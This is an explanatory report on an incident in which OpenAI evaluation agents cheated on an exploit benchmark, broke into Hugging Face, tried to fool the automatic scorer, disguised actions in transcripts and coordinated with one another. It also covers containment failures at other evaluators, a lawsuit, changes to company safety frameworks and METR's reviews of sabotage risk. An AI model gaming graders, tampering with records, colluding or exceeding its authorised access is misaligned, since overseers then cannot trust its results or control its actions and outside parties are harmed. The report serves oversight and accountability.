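Agents started looking for ways to cheat when they could not solve their tasks. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit through the intended flaw. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task.

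The agents kept working after they had the flags, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained them. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not implemented the check the agents expected, so they could have submitted their flags and received a perfect score. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have taken this as evidence of skill.

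The attack involved more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. An OpenAI researcher suggested that the agents may have followed one another's requests because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain settings. The investigators could not pursue this because it was outside the scope of their investigation.

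### How good was the evidence?

On their first two visits, Wijk and colleagues worked from about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's reasoning and actions, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them 1,196 more, with some overlap, from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. To test whether the set was complete, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that they could read a bit over 90% of that activity.

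This was a good check because it compared one company record with another instead of accepting OpenAI's selection. But it could not have proved much more than it did. Even if the investigators had traced all 100 messages, the formula for clean runs shows that up to 3% of all messages could still have been unaccounted for, at 95% confidence.

The agents could also have changed the records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained actions that agents had disguised. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of the technique, but could not rule out subtler uses. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, the day after agents regained administrator access. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that the agents altered the board in any way that mattered, but could not rule it out.

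Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only some of it. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

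Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively towards Hugging Face. When the investigators asked a second Sol agent to review the case, it replied that the first Sol agent may have been too harsh. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had. Another developer's model would have been an obvious choice for a second review, but using one could have meant sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor. The investigators say they could not have covered nearly this much material in six days without AI help.

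Other gaps came from limited access. OpenAI had locked away the research model after the incident, so nobody could question it or run it again. The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They never learned why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They also relied on company attestations for some facts, including that the transcripts were unredacted and that they had missed no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July.

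OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in the private version, and removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report notes. The investigators also admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

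### Where OpenAI's account differs

The two reports agree on the main events and the leading role of the research model. They also agree that the agents were trying to deceive automatic graders, with little or no sign that they tried to deceive people. The reports disagree about the motive. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, and Fortune (2026) gave the same explanation for the attack in July.

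Each explanation may be true of some of the 700 agents, but METR's has detailed support as a general account. The investigators found that by 10 July most of the board's messages were about fooling the evaluation, although they relied on Sol to sort the messages by purpose. The disagreement matters for prevention. If agents want the answers, a developer can remove the impossible tasks and keep solutions out of reach. But agents that want to defeat the grader may also try to defeat other systems that check their work, including safety monitors.

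The reports are also hard to reconcile on tampering. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see, but Wijk and colleagues found false outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. OpenAI's monitors may use a different record, but METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had not agreed to check it. The reports also disagree on how many working Hugging Face credentials one agent found on the morning of 10 July. METR says two, and OpenAI says 14.

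OpenAI's report covers much that METR's does not, including the earlier warnings and the later attacks on OpenAI's own systems. It also offers an explanation, based on a review of a training run that had contributed to the research model. OpenAI found that the model had increasingly probed its surroundings for unintended tools during that run, and that training had sometimes rewarded this. The finding is easier to believe because it is embarrassing for OpenAI.

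Other claims in the report are more convenient for OpenAI. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also says a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's harness and instructions. OpenAI worked with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its understanding of the incident, but it had retained CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers. When a METR employee and a Redwood employee later spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's monitoring, they found a number of new vulnerabilities, according to METR.

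OpenAI also changed its description of the research model. In July it called the model "pre-release", Axios reported. In August it described the model as a prototype that it had not intended to release. Whether OpenAI planned to release the model affects how relevant the incident is to its products, and METR had only OpenAI's statement on this point.

### Other tests that reached real systems

Outside evaluators had containment failures too. OpenAI (2026) described two of them on 4 August, both involving its models.

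At Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, someone had left internet access open by mistake. Irregular had told the models that they were offline and asked them to attack a fictional target. The target's name happened to match a real web address, and a model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July, paused the evaluations and found no effects beyond the site's own data, though its audit was still under way. Related incidents in the same test environment involved other developers' models. Internet access was also a mistake in Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations.

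UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. It told them which simulated networks they could attack, but not what they were allowed to do on the open internet. In runs that began on 25 July, UK AISI identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which used real outside services without permission both times, and the rest involved another developer's model. Monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. UK AISI told OpenAI on 3 August.

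These failures call for different precautions. Irregular could probably have found its mistake by trying to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before the test began. That check would not have helped UK AISI, which needed clear rules for the agents and close monitoring of their traffic. It would not have been enough for OpenAI, because its agents found their own way out.

Evaluators also have to protect themselves from ordinary attackers. METR disclosed in August that someone had stolen one of its access keys for public models and that attackers later probed its public systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A developer that gives an outside evaluator deep access also relies on that evaluator's security.

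### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, accusing it of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance. No court has tested the allegations, as The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and to impose financial penalties, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

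California's complaint calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had allegedly tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its inquiry. The state says OpenAI answered subpoenas with some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

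Bonta also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents about 80 times during testing. The figure is "over 80 times" in the complaint and "at least 80" in the press release, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). In Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour and alleged*, Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents". The figure is hard to interpret without a definition of losing control, because a brief, harmless connection to an outside website might count the same as the attack on Hugging Face. The attorney general's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents.

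OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. He also said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, The Vanguard USA reports.

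METR had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, which are central to California's case, or whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. Its independent report is therefore little help to OpenAI on these two points, and it cannot confirm California's allegations about them either.

### Checking that a test was isolated

A developer that publishes a sandbox result usually implies that the sandbox contained the agent being tested. OpenAI still states in a heading of its August report that tests like ExploitGym "were conducted in a secure environment". The section under that heading describes the controls OpenAI had designed, but the claim that they worked needs separate evidence.

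The most direct evidence comes from comparing a record of every outgoing network connection with the connections the test was supposed to allow. This record and the logs of the agents' actions must be kept where the agents cannot reach them. METR argued in October that developers should treat their monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

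An outsider should also see both the alerts and what staff did about them. A list of alerts alone would have shown that OpenAI's monitoring worked on 27 June, but not that the company let the test continue anyway.

OpenAI told METR that the 6 July rebuild had erased the earlier message board, but it says in its own report that it preserved the old service's storage. If the earlier messages survive there, an investigator could use them to check OpenAI's account of June. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the rebuild.

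This helps the victims only if somebody tells them quickly. Reuters reports that AI companies have often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers found them. On 16 September OpenAI published a disclosure framework, promising to lean towards transparency even when unsure how significant an incident was. To verify that promise, an outsider would need the full list of incidents, including those OpenAI decided not to publish.

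### METR's proposal for investigating incidents

On 28 July, one day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for outside investigations, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. The Decoder describes two sets of questions.

The first set concerns what happened. Investigators would establish which models took part, under what conditions and with what safeguards, and how the agents' reasoning developed. They would also ask whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

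The second set concerns the causes. Investigators would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs, find out whether it emerged suddenly, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address its causes. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months and would require deep access. A narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

The Hugging Face investigation was the narrower kind. It answered most of the first set of questions but did not examine whether the agents would have gone further. To find out, investigators would probably have to run the model again in new scenarios. OpenAI had good reason to restrict access to the model after the attack, so a full investigation would need a safe way to run it under supervision. The agreed scope left out all of the second set of questions, and the only public explanation of how training produced the behaviour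 comes from OpenAI.

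## Company safety frameworks: Anthropic's rewritten policy and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI had a safety framework in force when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Days after the company admitted its role, two advocacy groups told Fortune (2026) that the internal model involved seemed to have reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI must have certain safeguards in place before it continues development. Outsiders could read this rule but lacked access to the evidence needed to apply it.

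### The parts of a framework

Most frameworks consist of if-then commitments: if a model reaches a certain ability, the developer will put certain safeguards in place. Each commitment has up to six parts:

- a risk domain, such as biological weapons or hacking
- a threshold, the level of ability at which the danger rises
- the tests or other evidence that show whether a model has reached it
- the safeguards the developer must then have
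- the people who decide whether the evidence and the safeguards are good enough
- the exceptions, in which the developer may depart from the rule

Strict thresholds do not bind a company if the exceptions are wide or if the company alone decides when the thresholds apply. These terms get less attention than the thresholds themselves.

### From a test result to a release

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was in force from May 2025 to February 2026. A model crossed the policy's CBRN-3 threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

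1. Anthropic ran preliminary tests. It began a full assessment if a model showed a fourfold gain in "effective compute" (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting had built up.
2. Staff mapped the ways in which someone might misuse the model, then tested a version without its safety training. They had to try as hard as a realistic attacker would, and to forecast how far the results might improve before the next round.
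3. They wrote a report arguing that the model was far enough below the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the argument succeeded.
4. If it failed, Anthropic treated the model as having crossed the threshold. The model then needed "ASL-3" safeguards, which had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the model's weights from most thieves, though not from the most capable states.
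5. A further report argued that the safeguards met this standard, and the same two people decided. Before going ahead they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. They did not need the approval of either.

The rule in step 4 was the best part of this design because it required more protection when there was doubt. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and says it has taken this precautionary approach whenever it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold. The weak point was that two senior people at the company judged both reports. They also settled any ambiguity in the policy's wording, which Anthropic would aim to clarify in the next update.

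### Three separate checks

Outsiders can ask whether a company's safety framework is adequate, whether the company followed it, and whether the company changed it when it began to constrain its decisions. The first two questions are separate, because a company could fully comply with an inadequate framework or quietly violate a good one.

Someone with expertise in the risk can begin to judge whether a safety framework is adequate from its published text, but checking whether a company followed its framework requires internal records. Anthropic promises to commission an outside review of whether it followed its own framework roughly once a year, but the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that the chief executive received a report on a model's abilities without checking whether the report was right.

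In October 2024 Anthropic also reviewed its own compliance with its first policy and listed several shortcomings. It had finished one round of tests three days late, some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that these shortcomings posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six and removed the specific margin. It had a decent reason for allowing more time, since rushed tests are often poor, and few companies publish such a list at all. Still, Anthropic itself found the breaches, decided how serious they were and rewrote the rules.

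Changes to a safety framework are the easiest of these things to check for outsiders, who need only the old text, the new text and the dates. Anthropic publishes all three, along with a changelog.

### What Anthropic now promises about pausing

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It greatly narrowed the commitment to pause.

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
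|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards are not ready | Use equivalent interim measures or withdraw the model; pause training of equally capable models until security is adequate | No general commitment to pause |
| Anthropic has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model | Same rule | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Same rule | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
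| A competitor goes ahead without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own requirements, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press for regulation | No commitment to delay |

In version 3.0, a model counted as "highly capable" only if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, into one. A model that could help experts design a new pathogen, but could not speed up AI research this much, would not trigger any commitment to delay. Anthropic promises to extend its existing protections to cover such a model, and recommends considerably stronger ones for the whole industry.

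The old commitment was not absolute either, because a footnote in version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a less careful competitor had passed a threshold or was about to. The rewritten policy makes that exception close to the general rule. Anthropic has not promised to wait if two companies reach the highest level together and one of them has weak safeguards, which is probably when waiting would hurt Anthropic most.

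Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons for rewriting its policy. The thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish. US policy has meanwhile shifted towards competitiveness and away from regulation. Some of the strongest safeguards may also be impossible for a single company. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

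These reasons reflect a collective action problem. If careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the world may be no safer. Anthropic says it could have kept the policy's old structure by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic is basically giving up on hard commitments and will rely on arguments that seem reasonable to itself. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, one of the groups that spoke to Fortune in July, includes the rewrite in a list of complaints that thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He says that it abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk.

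Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would do little good, but the critics are right that outsiders can now rely on the policy less. The remaining commitments depend on Anthropic's estimate of its lead and of its competitors' safeguards. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether these commitments apply, so an outsider has little hope of checking.

Version 3.0 did add some controls. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that competitors already pose, the board and the Trust must both approve the report, whereas before Anthropic only had to inform them. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, though it decides for itself whether it has met them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic marked one goal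 as complete in October, almost three months early, after comparing its automated search for jailbreaks with the results of its bounty programme.

Anthropic can still pause voluntarily. It added a statement to this effect in April, and by July the policy included a promise to "strongly consider" pausing in cases that the commitments do not cover. In November, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted this. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the same essay by Amodei as announcing a pause in general releases. The difference matters because a company that only holds back releases can go on training stronger models. Either kind of delay is evidence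 that Anthropic will sometimes stop without being forced to, but outsiders could not have predicted it from the policy or held Anthropic to it.

### Thresholds that move

Some less publicized changes to the policy deserve as much attention as the pause. In May 2025, the same month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard they had to meet. The standard had excluded only theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but it now excluded theft by any employee with access to the systems that process the model's weights. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal the weights and that jailbreaks were the more likely route to misuse. That is plausible, but the change made the standard easier to meet just as it began to apply.

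Anthropic dropped a threshold for AI research in a similar way. On 10 February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced the old thresholds with a new set that did not include this one. However, Anthropic was already writing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models without waiting for them to cross the threshold, and the new policy requires risk reports on all its public models.

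Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, makes two further revisions, one of which changes the threshold for novel weapons. The threshold was previously a model that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams, and is now a model that can substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. This sounds like a higher bar, though Anthropic describes it as a better match for the threat. Anthropic used the new threshold in September when it wrote that Claude Opus 5.5 lacked the abilities that matter for novel weapons.

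For AI research, a model now crosses the threshold if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if overall AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. If progress would otherwise have slowed to half its usual rate and AI tools restored it, Anthropic would not count this under the second condition. It argues that progress at a steady overall rate is likely to stay steady, and that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. But a model that can double the speed of research has that ability whether or not something else is slowing the field down.

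Anthropic openly lists both of these revisions in its August risk report. But readers cannot tell from the published texts whether staff had already seen test results that made the old thresholds awkward.

### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, "High" is the level below "Critical". OpenAI had judged an earlier coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to be very capable at cybersecurity but below High. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High, "activating the associated safeguards", although the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says there was no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

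The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' policies, argued that OpenAI had activated only some of the safeguards it needed. The group interpreted a High rating in cybersecurity as also requiring protection against misalignment, such as a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put this protection in place. Fortune (2026) reported that the measures OpenAI announced at the launch were safety training, automated monitoring, restricted access to advanced abilities, and enforcement backed by threat intelligence. Most of these target people who misuse a model.

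Nolan (2026) reports OpenAI's reply in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The company said it needed the extra safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the system card. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that OpenAI's internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy.

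Calvin answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex.

Whether OpenAI broke its framework depends first on what the rule meant. If the Midas Project's reading is right, the model's long-range autonomy is irrelevant, and OpenAI broke the framework unless it had the safeguards in place without saying so. If OpenAI's reading is right, the answer also depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy, which OpenAI cannot measure directly.

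The public documents do not settle either question. Earlier drafts of the framework, or records of how staff applied it before anyone complained, might show what OpenAI originally meant. To judge the autonomy question, an outsider would need the proxy tests, the scores, the threshold for failing, and proof that OpenAI set that threshold in advance. The benchmark argument does not settle the autonomy question either, because a measure such as METR's time horizon does not show how long a model can work alone.

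OpenAI also treated uncertainty inconsistently. It could not prove that the model had reached High in cybersecurity, so it assumed that it had. It could not properly measure long-range autonomy either, but it went without the extra safeguards because that capability had not been demonstrated. Under Anthropic's step 4, the same uncertainty would have counted in favor of the safeguards.

OpenAI's reading may well be sincere, but the company explained it in the document that accompanied the release, so only its own staff could have objected beforehand. The charge also mattered legally, because a California law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

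The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a consistent pattern of companies setting aside commitments that conflict with releasing a model. The GPT-5.3-Codex case fits this pattern but is weak evidence for it, because the group and OpenAI still disagree about what OpenAI committed to.

### What scorecards measure

Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had signed up to from 2023 onwards. They used a detailed rubric based on the commitments and judged each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%.

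Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, which means the other five averaged about 54%. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence for the points in their rubric, not that the company leaves its weights unprotected. A company with excellent security might keep quiet about it to avoid helping thieves.

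The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of outside experts gives companies letter grades based on public material and an optional company survey. In the December 2025 edition, the panel graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI that might threaten humanity's existence.

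Scorecards like these measure disclosure more than conduct, so neither could have settled the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. They can show that a company has no framework, or has published nothing about a promise it made, and the embarrassment may push it to do better. But a company can also raise its score by publishing more documents without changing how it trains or releases its models.

### Frameworks as early versions

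Holden Karnofsky, in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), defended frameworks as early versions that companies should revise as they learn. He argued that if companies waited for a mature science of AI risk, they might have no commitments in place when dangerous abilities arrived. Karnofsky has a stake in the matter because he is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in 2025.

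Anthropic's experience supports part of this defence. The company says its policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. Anthropic also announced and explained its later revisions. It made the version 3.0 changes before its models had reached the highest levels, which is better than abandoning a promise once it falls due.

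But Karnofsky's argument justifies changes to tests and thresholds much better than it justifies a retreat from the commitment to pause. Anthropic did learn that its thresholds were ambiguous, but it had known about the competition from the start, which is why the old policy contained an exception for it.

The defence hardly helps OpenAI in the GPT-5.3-Codex case, because OpenAI interpreted its existing framework rather than revising it before the release. An early version of a framework can constrain a company only if it stays in force until the company replaces it. Companies could make their revisions more credible by changing rules only before they have test results for the next model, and by getting outside approval for any change that loosens a rule.

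### Safety cases

A threshold rule depends on whether a model has crossed a set limit. In a safety case, the developer makes a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic has moved toward safety cases in version 3.0 of its policy, which mostly replaces lists of required controls with a recommendation that developers make a "strong argument" that each risk is contained.

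In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier reinforcement-learning runs, in which a model learns by attempting tasks and receiving rewards. The timing is important. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never released, so a check just before release would have come too late. A safety case for such a run might start from the claim that the model will not cause serious harm outside its training environment, and support it with narrower claims:

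- the environment has no route to outside systems
- the training does not reward the model for looking for one
- monitoring would detect an attempt
- staff would stop the run when an alert came

Each of these claims needs its own evidence, such as network logs, a review of what the training rewards, simulated attacks and records of past alerts. Separate evidence makes it easier for a reviewer to find the weakest claim. ExploitGym was a test, not a training run, but a similar argument for it would have failed at the last claim because staff let the run continue after an alert.

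A safety case can still be persuasive when the system it describes is unsafe. Its writers choose the claims, and they may leave out a danger that nobody has thought of. Anthropic also admits that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument. It says the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. For now, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer usually make that decision.

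## Outside reviews of company risk reports: METR and Anthropic

Outsiders have begun to assess the arguments in company risk reports, though they cannot approve or block anything. METR has published several such reviews. Some people took its early tests of versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for audits, but METR said that nobody should consider them audits of either model. Its staff had worked under nondisclosure agreements, with no right or duty to tell outsiders what they found, and nobody formally expected the results to influence a release. OpenAI also did not let them fine-tune GPT-4 or test the final version.

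The reviews that METR has published since October 2025 go further, and they follow roughly the same steps.

1. The company writes a report arguing that a certain risk from its models is low.
2. It gives the reviewers non-public evidence, including any passages that it plans to remove from the public version.
3. The reviewers question staff and ask for further records.
4. They grade the main claims for the quality of the information and the reasoning, and say whether they agree.
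5. The company can revise its report before the reviewers publish.

METR calls an issue "significant" if it creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not overturn the main conclusion, and "critical" if it would make METR disagree with that conclusion. METR has recorded no critical issues in the three reviews described here, although it came close in one.

### The pilot review of Claude Opus 4

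In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage. They defined sabotage as misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They considered nine ways this might happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. They based their whole case on the claims that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at long and complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

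METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the non-public material METR saw, which included the full report, a critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below a higher threshold for autonomy.

METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions for the company to confirm. One was that nobody had trained the model to hide a relevant ability. METR cannot publish the answers. To check them, it asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers, and it arranged to interview employees who had not yet seen them. An employee who knew the facts but not the official answer might reveal a discrepancy. METR had completed only one interview by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies.

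The checklist led to the review's most useful discovery. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, which would make its reasoning less useful to monitors. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR attributed the mistake to miscommunication inside the company. A company's attestation can therefore be wrong even when nobody intends to mislead, and a reviewer who had accepted the first answer would have missed the error.

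METR agreed that the risk was low. It mainly objected that a model might not need complex reasoning to hide a bad aim. Training could have taught Opus 4 to conceal such aims, or to recognise a test, with little or no reasoning. In that case the behaviour tests would be weaker evidence than Anthropic claimed. METR still thought this unlikely, given Opus 4's limited abilities and METR's experience with earlier models.

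METR's draft review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The published review lists only three significant and nine minor issues because Anthropic had dealt with many of the earlier ones. Some of the published issues are new.

### Judging what the company removes

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. METR judged them by four criteria, which it also used in its next review. The public report redacts, for example, Anthropic's estimate of how much more effective compute it used to train Opus 4 than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. A modest increase would make a dramatic jump in ability less likely.

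| Criterion | Question | METR's judgment of the compute estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of material did the company remove, and how much? | A small technical detail, with the gap marked in the public text |
| Justification | Do the company's stated reasons hold up? | Yes, because the figure is commercially sensitive |
| Balance | Is the trade-off with the public's interest in transparency reasonable? | Yes, and at METR's suggestion the public report mentions that Anthropic shared an estimate |
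| Materiality | Does the missing material affect METR's view of the claims? | Yes, it helped METR to judge how capable Opus 4 was |

Readers can use these criteria to learn whether something important is missing. But the criteria only cover whether a redaction is fair, and METR could not directly verify that the estimate was accurate.

They also apply only to passages that a company cuts from a report, not to evidence it never included. The automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report had no redactions for METR to comment on, yet it relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have left that evidence out.

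### Claude Opus 4.6 and the limits of behaviour tests

Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 again put the risk at "very low but not negligible". METR received it on 11 February 2026, asked more than two dozen questions and sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* covers the revised version Anthropic sent back on 3 March. METR also saw the five passages Anthropic redacted and a draft of an internal critique. It found the redactions acceptable but thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

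METR agreed with the overall conclusion but was "uncertain" about one of the four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR expected the model to recognise that the scenarios were artificial, and Anthropic had not examined in depth how this affected the model's behaviour. Anthropic's tests had also missed some minor misbehaviour, so they might have missed worse problems too. While measuring the model's time horizon, METR found 19 runs in which the model cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, although the set-up and the checks for cheating differed.

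METR added that its confidence rested partly on Opus 4.6 having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but anyone deciding whether to release the model would not have had it.

Anthropic privately told METR that its tests of whether Opus 4.6 could secretly carry out a suspicious side task had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than the published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the score, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors. METR also withdrew an objection after Anthropic privately explained why the model had become more willing to help with AI safety research. That explanation is not public.

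After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. In the first version, for instance, Anthropic had not clearly stated which abilities a model would need for sabotage. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions. This is better than publishing only the second review, because readers can see the weaknesses that Anthropic had missed or had not thought worth fixing.

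Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review. It used its editorial control only to have METR rephrase one minor point about the model's training. METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

### A survey of 16 employees

In the February Risk Report, Anthropic also argued that Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. It used AI research as an early indicator for other fields because it understood AI research best. Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, so the company concluded that the risk was low in every field. The evidence came mainly from a survey of 16 employees, because most of Anthropic's automated tests had become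 too easy to be informative.

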